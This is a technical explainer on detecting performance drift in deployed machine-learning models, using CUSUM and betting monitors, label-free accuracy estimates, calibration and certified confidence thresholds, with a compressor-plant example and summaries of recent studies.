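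Engineers can wait for labels and count the errors, estimate the error rate without labels, or combine a few labels with many predictions. Waiting requires the fewest assumptions but takes the longest.

### Counting errors with a CUSUM chart

One day's 20 labels from the compressor plant are weak evidence of whether the error rate has risen. Two or more of the 20 outputs are wrong on about 19% of days when the error rate is 4%, and on about 48% of days when it is 8%. The plant therefore needs to combine the evidence from many days.

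The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does this with a running total:

1. Choose the acceptable error rate, here 4%, and the rate the chart should detect, here 8%.
2. Start the total at zero.
3. For each wrong output, add ln(0.08 / 0.04) = 0.693.
4. For each right output, add ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −0.0426.
5. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
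6. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a limit, here ln(1000) = 6.9.

Each amount is the logarithm of how many times more likely the result is at an error rate of 8% than at 4%. About 16 correct outputs cancel one error. A day with one error lowers the total by 0.12, and a day with two errors raises it by 0.62. While the error rate is 4%, the total keeps returning to zero.

If the rate jumps to 8%, the average change per label is 0.08 × 0.693 − 0.92 × 0.0426 = 0.0163. Dividing 6.9 by 0.0163 gives about 420 labels, or 21 days of inspections. The labels arrive 14 days late, so the alarm comes about 35 days after the jump. By then the model has returned about 35,000 outputs, of which about 2,800 were wrong, 1,400 more than the managers accept. The standard deviation of the wait is about 250 labels, so the alarm could easily come nearly two weeks earlier or later.

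Larger increases are easier to detect. A jump to 16% would take about 90 labels to detect, or less than five days of inspections. A rise to 6% would take well over 1,000 labels, because the chart's steps are designed for 8% and almost cancel out at 6%. If the plant doubled its inspections to 40 a day, it would detect the jump to 8% after about 11 days of inspections instead of 21, but more inspections would not remove the 14-day delay.

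### Tests that allow daily checks

The chart can also be understood as a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 4%. An engineer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it after each wrong output and multiplies it by 0.958 after each right one. At an error rate of 4%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 0.958 = 1. At a lower rate, it shrinks on average. If the error rate is 4% or lower, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, according to a theorem called Ville's inequality.

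With an anytime-valid test, staff can check the result after every label and stop whenever they like, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. An ordinary test at the 5% level gives no such guarantee if it is repeated daily.

The drawback is that a stake shrinks while the model works well. After 100 days at an error rate of 4%, it would typically be so small that a jump to 8% would need about 1,800 labels, or 90 days of inspections, to bring it up to 20. The CUSUM chart avoids this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. However, the chart no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm and guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chart that raises an alarm at a stake of 1,000 will run for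 at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm.

The guaranteed average of 1,000 labels between false alarms, or 50 days at the plant, is a minimum. This chart's real average is around 100,000 labels, or 13 years. If the managers could accept one false alarm a year, they could lower the limit from 6.9 to about 4.3 and detect the jump to 8% after about 13 days of inspections instead of 21. Simulating the chart before choosing its limit is therefore worthwhile.

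The CUSUM chart assumes that the plant knows its acceptable error rate and that every output is either right or wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a more general test for any measure of error that has a maximum value. It has three steps:

1. From labelled reference data, calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound on its average error rate since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times at once.
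3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerated increase.

The engineer can keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% by allowing each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The test works for any kind of shift, including a gradual one, and it works when labels arrive late.

The choice of bound affects how large a rise in the error rate must be before it counts as an increase. Suppose the model was wrong on 80 of the plant's 2,000 labelled reference readings, or 4%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that does not account for how much the errors vary, gives an upper bound of 7%. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes gives about 5%. With the looser bound, even a rise to 8% would barely count as an increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that account for the variation. A plant with a fixed limit on the error rate can also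 compare the lower bound directly with that limit, without using the reference data.

The average error rate since monitoring began also responds slowly to a late change. After 100 days at 4%, the model would have to run at 8% for another 100 days before the average reached 6%. To avoid this delay, engineers can start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm as soon as any test does, though this takes much more computation. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method is expected to detect larger increases in error sooner, so here too the most harmful shifts are the quickest to detect.

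### Estimating the error rate from the model's confidence

Many classifiers give each output a confidence score. If the scores are calibrated, outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, so the average confidence of a batch equals its expected accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists many studies that estimate accuracy this way. A common version, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), can also estimate other performance measures.

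Suppose the compressor model's confidence scores match its accuracy, 97% at full load and 88% at part load. When the share of part-load readings rises from 10% to 60%, as in the earlier example, the average confidence falls from 96.1% to 91.6%. The implied error rates, 3.9% and 8.4%, are both correct, and the plant has the second figure on the evening of the change instead of five weeks later.

The estimate fails when the confidence scores are no longer calibrated. The plant's new seals would not change the readings or the scores, so CBPE would keep returning 3.9% however many outputs were wrong. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses CBPE to estimate how well a model identifies objects in the sky, therefore notes that the method assumes there is no concept drift. In preliminary tests on other datasets, the estimates were less accurate when there was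 concept drift.

Label shift also breaks the calibration, though it may still trigger an alarm. The bad batch of bearings raised the error rate to 8.1%. Before the change, about 1% of "normal" outputs and 42% of "inspect" outputs were wrong. If the model's confidence still reflects those figures, CBPE will estimate an error rate of 11.7%, because the model now returns "inspect" far more often. The plant would be right to investigate, even though the estimate would be 3.6 percentage points too high.

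Even under pure covariate shift, the scores may be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) concludes that calibration cannot be guaranteed in general if the change in inputs is unknown and can take any form. Calibrating the scores beforehand helps only partly. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* points out that the usual methods adjust the scores over all cases together, so confidence in a rare class such as "inspect" can still be wrong.

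Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, tested CBPE together with a drift detector by adding random noise to the inputs of several models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On household spending survey data, one kind of noise left one model's AUC at 87%. The drift detector raised an alarm for every batch, while CBPE correctly raised none. On crime data, stronger noise lowered the AUC from 90% to 81%, and both methods raised alarms. These results are encouraging, but noise in the recorded inputs resembles the effect of a faulty sensor more than a change in the world, and the experiments did not test concept drift.

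CBPE also gives one estimate for all cases together and cannot show which group is affected or why performance has fallen. When Zafar and colleagues added strong noise to the age and race fields of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, accuracy for the protected group fell only from 64% to 60%. But the share of people in that group whom the model wrongly marked as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70%.

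Importance weighting does not use the confidence scores. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, it gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble the current inputs. If part-load readings have risen from 10% to 60% of the total, each part-load reading in the reference data counts six times as much as before, and each full-load reading 0.44 times. The weighted error rate is again 8.4%. This method also assumes that the right answer for each input has stayed the same, and it cannot work if the reference data contain no part-load readings.

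The choice of method can make a large difference to detection power. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) introduces a new way of weighting the reference cases and compares it with three existing estimators on simple linear models, using artificial covariate shifts that affected few features. The new method's detection power was 0.848, compared with about 0.14 for the others. All such methods depend on some assumption about the shift. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) notes that performance can be estimated without labels only under additional constraints. Nobody can confirm from the unlabelled data alone that those constraints hold.

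### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A small number of labels can correct a large number of uncertain estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model, here called the helper, to guess the right answers for unlabelled cases. Their method, PPRM, estimates the error rate as follows:

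estimate = helper's error estimate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate − helper's error estimate) on labelled cases

Suppose the plant has 10,000 unlabelled readings and 200 labelled ones from the same ten days. The helper's output differs from the compressor model's on 7% of the unlabelled readings and 6% of the labelled ones. According to the labels, the model was wrong on 8% of the labelled readings. The helper therefore underestimates the error rate by two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 7% + (8% − 6%) = 9%.

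This estimate is right on average even if the helper is poor, because the labelled cases also show the helper's mistakes. A good helper makes the estimate less variable, so the monitor can detect a real increase sooner. PPRM uses the same kind of bounds as Podkopaev and Ramdas and gives the same guarantee against false alarms. It requires some true labels at every step and an error measure with a maximum value, but no assumptions about the helper or the shift. The software can also reduce the helper's influence when the helper's guesses do not match the labels.

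In the experiments, each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, and the researchers allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the first task, they monitored an image classifier while noise in the images gradually increased. The average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the labels. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When the classifier also served as the helper, with a different measure of error, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at 790.

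The second task was to monitor a small language model that answered questions. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions that it could not answer correctly, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only test at about step 530. PPRM's alarm came earlier with a better helper, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small language model. In a separate experiment with an inaccurate helper, PPRM was about as fast as the labels-only test if it could adjust the helper's influence, but could be slower if that influence was fixed.

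These gains are modest, and even the best result came 250 steps after the hard questions began. PPRM also doesn't shorten the label delay, because the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same period. At the compressor plant, the most recent estimate would still describe the model's performance two weeks ago. The method is most useful where labels are expensive but quick, for example when a clinician can judge an answer in a few minutes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for labels that arrive only at some steps, but between those steps it relies on assumptions about the unlabelled data that are hard to check.

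### Telling covariate shift from concept drift

After an alarm, engineers need to know what has changed. If the inputs have moved into a region the model rarely saw in training, more data from that region may help. If the right answers have changed, the old labels are misleading. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that helps to distinguish these two situations, but it needs a label for every case it examines.

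WATCH compares the model's error on each new case with its errors on reference cases. For a model that predicts a number, the error is the distance between the prediction and the true value. It then calculates a p-value, the share of cases with an error at least as large as the new one. The p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small values become more common if the model gets worse. WATCH bets against an even spread and raises an alarm when its stake reaches a set limit. If that limit is 100 times the starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

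A second monitor looks only at the inputs and places its own bets. When its stake passes a set level, WATCH starts to give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. If the model's errors are normal for inputs of this kind, the main monitor stays quiet. Together the two monitors suggest a diagnosis:

- If only the input monitor detects a change, the covariate shift is probably benign.
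- If both detect a change, the covariate shift is probably too extreme for the weighting to correct.
- If only the main monitor detects a change, the cause is probably concept drift.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An increase in young adult patients would be a benign shift if the model already predicts well for them. A much older population than in the training data would trigger both monitors. A new microbe especially dangerous to children would trigger only the main monitor. However, if the microbe arrived along with a change in the patients' ages, both monitors could react, and the rule would wrongly indicate covariate shift alone.

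The researchers tested the diagnosis on a survey of medical spending, averaging 200 runs for each kind of shift, and the two monitors worked as intended. In the benign case, the inputs changed after 500 of 3,000 test cases, but the model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least the target 90% of the time. An ordinary betting monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a smaller test with brightened photographs, WATCH raised an alarm only for the most severe change, not for the mild and moderate ones.

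Prinster and colleagues also measured how many cases each method needed to detect concept drift in three datasets. They compared WATCH with the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas, first limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, then requiring an average of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, average of 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average of 20,000 |
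|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

Under the 1% limit, WATCH was more than three times as fast. Under the limit on average time, which suits a plant that resets its monitor after each false alarm, WATCH was only slightly faster for medical spending and no faster for bicycle rentals. A betting monitor without weighting was as fast as WATCH in every case, so the weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection.

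WATCH doesn't test directly for a higher error rate. It can bet on unusually small errors as well as large ones, so an improvement in the model's accuracy could also cause an alarm. An alarm could also mean that the software has estimated the weights badly. Earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption needed for the general theory. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected this, and they explain that the assumption always holds in the setting they tested, so the experimental results stand.

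### Detecting harm without labels in tabular models

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor called CALD for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), a newer kind of model that includes TabPFN and TabICL. A PFN is first trained on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can then give it a table of past patients with known outcomes, and it will predict the outcomes of new patients without further training.

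CALD needs labels for a set of older cases, called the anchor set, but not for the new batch. The software briefly retrains the last part of a copy of the model to answer the anchor cases correctly while contradicting the original model's predictions for the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and the copy's error on the anchor set stays high. If the new cases are very different, the copy can change its answers for them without affecting the anchor cases, so the anchor error falls. An unusually low anchor error therefore triggers the alarm.

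To find out which results would be unusual, the researchers repeated the procedure 50 times with batches of 128 cases from the original data. They set the alarm limit at the lowest 5% of results. For new batches without a shift, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 7%. That 7% applies to each batch separately, so a plant that ran CALD every day would still face the problem of repeated testing.

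The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets and compared it with 15 other methods. They called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of harmful batches in six of seven datasets and 71% in the seventh, a heart disease dataset. On images of tissue from different hospitals, however, CALD detected every harmful batch with TabICL but only 19% with TabPFN.

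On the seven datasets with benign shifts, it often raised false alarms:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | False alarms with TabPFN | False alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 98% | 100% |
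| CelebA faces | −4.5 | 73% | 3% |

Some of the alarms labelled false may have been justified. The study counts a 4.4-point fall in accuracy on the bank data as benign, but the compressor plant cannot accept a four-point rise in error. The alarms on the diabetes data are harder to justify, because CALD raised one for nearly every batch even though accuracy improved.

Other methods generally did worse. A version of the MMD test detected at least 91% of harmful batches in six of seven datasets, but it also raised an alarm for every batch in five of the seven benign datasets. Nguyen and colleagues explain that no monitor of this kind can avoid false alarms completely, because accuracy falls only if more cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes. A monitor without labels can't locate that region, so it also responds to movement elsewhere.

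CALD has limited theoretical support. The researchers proved that the anchor error falls when a shift is severe enough, but the condition the proof requires did not hold in any of the ten benchmarks on which they checked it. They did find the predicted conflict between the two goals in nine of the ten. For the main results, they chose a training setting for each dataset using examples of the shift, which a real user would not have, though a fixed setting gave similar average detection rates. The method does not cover concept drift, pure label shift or engineering faults, so at the compressor plant it would offer no assurance against the new seals, the bad bearings or a stuck sensor.

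### Monitoring generated text

A language model that drafts documents has no simple error rate, because a draft can be wrong or unhelpful in many ways. A team could monitor one property, such as length, but would miss other changes. Zhou and colleagues' monitor chooses what to look for as documents arrive. Before each new document, it uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed and bets that the new document will show the same change. It then compares the new document with a fixed set of documents from before monitoring began, which must not be used to make the guess. In the main version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

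The guarantee is approximate because the average time to a false alarm only approaches the promised minimum as the comparison set grows. In simulations, 30 documents were enough, but 10 were too few for the longest target of 10,000 observations. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, and a provider that updates it without notice could cause false alarms. A team should use a fixed version for the monitor.

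Zhou and colleagues tested the method on an AI scribe, which drafts notes of medical visits, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated its model on 25 February 2026 without disclosing what had changed. For each of 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it, the researchers recorded how the clinician had edited the draft. These edits are a useful substitute for labels because they are available as soon as the clinician signs the note.

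The monitors that adapted to the data detected the update much faster than those with a fixed measure. The fastest used a numerical summary of the whole text, alone or with the yes-or-no questions. Monitors that used only the questions took longer to detect the update but gave the hospital's staff more useful information. In one run, the share of drafts that seemed to contain unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. The version with questions cost a median of $13.59 per run, for at most 250 notes.

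Many rheumatologists reported that the update had improved the notes' structure and made the information about medication more precise. The monitor detects any change in the edits, so it had probably raised an alarm about an improvement. Another run gave some evidence of the opposite, because the share of notes with edits that added or corrected details of treatment and medical history rose from 53% to 64%. To find out whether the new drafts contained more clinical errors, someone would have to check a random sample of them against the visits.

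## Holding back outputs the model is unsure of

A confidence threshold can stop a single wrong output, which a drift detector or an error chart cannot do, and it needs no labels once it is running. But it cannot stop errors that the model makes with high confidence, and drift often produces these.

Someone has to handle the outputs that a confidence threshold holds back. At the compressor plant, a technician could check the machine with a handheld vibration meter. In a hospital, a radiologist could read the scan without the model's suggestion.

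### Where confidence scores come from

Most classifiers compute a raw score z for each possible answer and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the confidence score is the largest of the resulting probabilities. If the compressor model gives "normal" a raw score of 4 and "inspect" a raw score of 0, its confidence in "normal" is 98%. The formula does not account for whether the reading resembles the training data, so a reading from a machine that was not in that data can also get 98%.

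Models that predict a number, such as the remaining life of an engine, can give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A wide interval indicates low confidence.

Developers can score a language model's confidence in several ways. Software can read the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that choose from a numbered list, for example to route a customer's message to the right department. Developers can also ask the model whether its proposed answer is correct, or to state its confidence as a percentage. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that stated percentages are often too high, and recommends testing a score before treating it as a probability. Stated percentages also tend to be round numbers. If a model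 states 90% for hundreds of answers, no cut-off can separate the good ones from the bad.

A model's confidence may also stay high when information is missing. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos with two thirds of the frames removed, and its confidence changed only modestly.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

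Like the error estimates built on confidence scores, a threshold that managers set at a particular probability works only if the scores are calibrated. The usual measure of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort labelled outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are right:

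ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total. Studies often use 15 bins, but this example uses two. Suppose 900 of the plant's 1,000 daily outputs have an average confidence of 99%, and 10 of them are wrong, for an accuracy of 98.9%. The other 100 have an average confidence of 80%, and 30 are wrong, for an accuracy of 70%. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of it comes from overconfidence in the smaller bin.

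Temperature scaling, the most common repair, divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the right answers most probable on a set of labelled cases that the model did not see in training. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. With T = 2, the raw scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence in "normal" falls from 98% to 88%. The model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same.

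Good calibration is not enough to make a threshold useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a well-calibrated model may give no information about individual cases. If the compressor model gave every output 96% confidence and was right 96% of the time, its ECE would be zero, but no cut-off could separate its errors from its correct outputs.

A confidence threshold depends on the order of the scores, and ideally errors score lowest. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that rescaling the scores does not change the accuracy of the selected outputs if it preserves their order. Temperature scaling always preserves the order when there are two possible answers, but it can occasionally reverse it when there are three or more. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*,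 Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example in which two outputs have confidences of 57.6% and 51.2%. At a temperature of 3, these become 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second output ranks higher.

Such reversals are rare. When Rabanser and Papernot tested three types of neural network on small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but barely changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They advise against histogram binning, another calibration method, because it gives all scores within a range the same value and so loses their order.

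### Choosing the threshold

Coverage is the share of outputs that the threshold lets through. A stricter threshold lowers both the coverage and, if the scores are in a good order, the error rate among the released outputs. Engineers can plot this trade-off from labelled cases. At the compressor plant, which has 40 errors in 1,000 outputs a day, it might look like this:

| Outputs held per day | Coverage | Errors held | Errors released | Error rate among released outputs |
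|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 95% | 20 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 30 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 80% | 34 | 6 | 0.8% |

A perfect ranking would put all 40 errors at the bottom, so the plant could stop them by holding only 40 outputs. If the scores contained no information, holding 100 outputs would catch about four errors and leave the error rate at 4%. Rabanser and Papernot recommend comparing the real curve with the perfect one, because the distance between them shows how much a better score could reduce the error rate. At 90% coverage, the plant's curve is 1.1 percentage points from the perfect one.

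Managers can choose a point on the curve by setting a limit on the error rate, by counting how many outputs their staff can review, or by comparing costs. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits C. K. Chow with the formal treatment of costs in 1970. A review that always finds the right answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the review. If a wrong output costs the plant as much as 20 reviews, the plant should hold any output with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, which means less than 95% confidence. This rule requires calibrated scores. If the model gives 97% confidence to outputs that are right only 90% of the time, the plant will release outputs it should have held.

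The plant can make the same comparison from the table, without calibrated scores. Holding 100 outputs instead of 50 catches ten more errors, or one for every five extra reviews. Holding 200 instead of 100 catches only four more, or one for every 25 extra reviews, and 25 reviews cost more than an error. The plant should therefore hold about 100.

In operation, the software needs a fixed cut-off on the score because the day's 100 least confident outputs aren't known until the evening. Engineers set the cut-off at the value below which 10% of the scores from the reference period fall. Setting it requires no labels, but estimating the error rate among outputs that score above it does.

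### Certifying a threshold

An error rate of 1.1% among the released outputs is only an estimate, and with few labelled cases the true rate could be much higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit. If k of n released cases with known answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate u at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ:

Σ C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

The sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With δ = 10%, the true error rate lies below the bound with at least 90% confidence. A threshold passes if its bound is below the managers' limit.

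The cases used for this test must not be the ones that engineers used to choose the threshold, since a threshold tends to look better on the cases that led to its choice. Suppose the plant uses half its labelled readings to choose a threshold and the other half to test it. If the test cases follow the pattern in the table above, with 10% held and 1.1% errors among the rest, the results are:

| Labelled readings | Test cases | Released | Errors released | Upper bound on error rate |
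|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 4.3% |
| 400 | 200 | 180 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 1.7% |

The estimated error rate is 1.1% in each row. But 200 readings, or ten days of inspections, are too few to certify even the 4% error rate that the managers accept without a threshold. To certify 2%, the plant needs far more than 400 readings. Even if the released cases contain no errors, the plant needs 45 of them to certify a limit of 5% and 230 to certify 1%.

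Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one will pass by luck. Saeed and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test, which tests the candidates one at a time, from strictest to most lenient. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the software holds every output.

In Saeed and colleagues' experiments with a 5% error limit, no threshold passed in five of six runs. In the sixth, the threshold that passed released only 17% of ordinary inputs. They had 400 test cases from the model's ordinary tasks, and the candidate thresholds released between 60 and 350 of them. The upper bound on the error rate fell below 5% only if the observed rate was below about 2% to 3%. In one of the five failures, a more lenient threshold would have passed, but the test ended when the strictest candidate failed. Strict thresholds can easily fail by chance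 because they release few cases. With 60 released cases, a single error raises the bound above 6%. Saeed and colleagues suggest using more labelled cases or testing the candidates in a better order, but they tried neither.

Buyers should also ask which error rate a certificate covers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* explains that some methods limit the share of all inputs that lead to a released error, which can differ greatly from the error rate among released outputs. If a system holds back 900 of 1,000 outputs and ten of the 100 it releases are wrong, the error rate is 1% of all inputs but 10% of released outputs. An operator who acts on the released outputs needs to know the second rate.

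Every such certificate assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. After a shift, the arithmetic is still correct, but only for the old conditions.

### Confident errors after a shift

Suppose drift doubles the plant's errors from 40 a day to 80, and the model has high confidence in 30 of the 40 new errors. The threshold still holds the 100 least confident outputs, of which 40 are now wrong. The other 40 errors are among the 900 released outputs, so the error rate of released outputs is 4.4%, above the managers' limit. The threshold still stops half the errors, and without it the operators would face an error rate of 8%. But the number of errors that reach them has risen fourfold, from 10 to 40, while the model's total errors have only doubled. The operators can't detect this from the number of held outputs, which is still 100.

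Lehmann and colleagues measured this effect on models that classify satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. About half were geospatial foundation models, which are trained on large collections of such images for use in many tasks. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. With clouds, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, and nearly all the models became overconfident. On clean images, holding back the least confident 10% of outputs raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank to about zero as the damage increased. For four encoders it fell slightly below zero, which means the outputs held back were more accurate on average than those released.

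Part of that decline is unavoidable. When only 15% of outputs are right, removing 10% of the outputs can raise accuracy to 16.7% at most, even if every removed output is wrong. On clean images, the largest possible gain is over nine percentage points. The area between the real trade-off curve and the perfect one is a fairer measure because it takes the model's accuracy into account. Under clouds, this area grew from 0.038 to 0.187 at the third level, so the order of the scores had also become much worse. Under motion blur, which left accuracy at 47% even at its worst, the area grew from 0.045 to 0.148. The motion blur result is stronger evidence about ordinary drift than the results for full cloud cover, since operators would have no good reason to use the model under full cloud cover.

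Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in two other settings. The first was a standard set of small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog, blur and noise. In the second, a model for detecting cancer in tissue slides received slides from a different hospital. In both, the curve moved further below the perfect one, and for the photographs the gap grew with the severity of the damage. The hospital result matters most in practice because nobody had altered the slides to make them difficult.

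Saeed and colleagues tested several rules for holding back uncertain decisions by language models. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released outputs. They used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They ran 27 tests per model, three for each of nine kinds of shifted input, including unfamiliar topics, a changed mix of right answers and reworded options.

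| Rule | Smaller model: outputs held | Tests above 10% error | Larger model: outputs held | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 57% | 15 of 27 | 45% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 62% | 5 of 27 | 44% | 3 of 27 |
| Learned score, stricter threshold | 65% | 3 of 27 | 48% | 2 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 46% | 14 of 27 | 26% | 9 of 27 |

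The learned score comes from a small statistical model that predicts errors from several signals, including the gap between the two most likely answers and the number of options. It ranked errors in almost the same order as the highest probability did. Saeed and colleagues think its advantage comes from allowing for the number of options, since a top probability of 60% means something different with four options than with 77. Conformal prediction sets are lists of candidate answers that should contain the right one for a chosen share of all inputs. The software released an output only if its list had a single entry, but this rule does not limit the error rate among released outputs.

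No confidence threshold could have made the smaller model reliable on the hardest tests. When it sorted bank customers' requests into 77 categories or financial news into 20, between 30% and 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong. In a separate test, the researchers removed the right answer from the list of options, so every choice was wrong, but their full system held back only about 40% of the outputs. A plant would face the same problem if a new kind of fault fitted none of the model's categories.

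Prediction intervals have similar weaknesses. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The most severe shifts included power-plant data from hotter weather than any in training and aircraft engines with a fault absent from the training data. Under these shifts, the 95% intervals from 11 of the methods contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. The other method could decline to answer, and did so for 85% of cases. Its remaining intervals were mostly reliable, but on a dataset of concrete strength they contained the true value only 67% of the time. Lawal and colleagues regard declining as a legitimate safety response when the old data contain no information about the new conditions. At that rate, however, people would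 have to handle most cases themselves.

### Recalibration and calibration alarms

Temperature scaling helps little after a shift if engineers fitted T to data from before the shift. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, the ECE of the models trained on satellite and aerial images was 0.400 at the third level of cloud without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Refitting T on recent labelled cases could correct the confidence, but the plant would have to wait two weeks for the labels. Refitting would also improve only the calibration, because temperature scaling does not change the order of the compressor model's outputs.

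Developers can also use new labels to certify a new threshold. Saeed and colleagues retrained their models on each new task, then used 160 labelled cases to choose and certify a threshold for it. In one task, half of the customer requests fitted none of the listed categories. The larger model could release 67% of its outputs on that task with an error rate of 3.5%, compared with none under the old thresholds. On financial news, however, it released only 7%, and 27% of those were wrong. The researchers call certification on so few cases fragile.

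*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, an alarm that detects changes in calibration, so engineers know when to recalibrate. It works with models that predict a probability distribution, and it needs the true outcomes. If a model predicts a bearing's temperature and the true temperature is higher than 70% of the predicted distribution, PITMonitor records 0.7. For a calibrated model, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model becomes overconfident, they cluster at both ends, because the true value falls outside the expected range too often. Like the betting monitors described earlier, PITMonitor bets against the claim that the pattern is stable, and it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

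Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams for each of three kinds of drift, with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the input range and spread. At 20 labels a day, these delays would be about four, nine and 96 days, plus the two-week wait for labels. ADWIN, an older detector that looks for a change in an average, had fewer false alarms (0.9% of streams) and shorter average delays (27, 27 and 115 cases).

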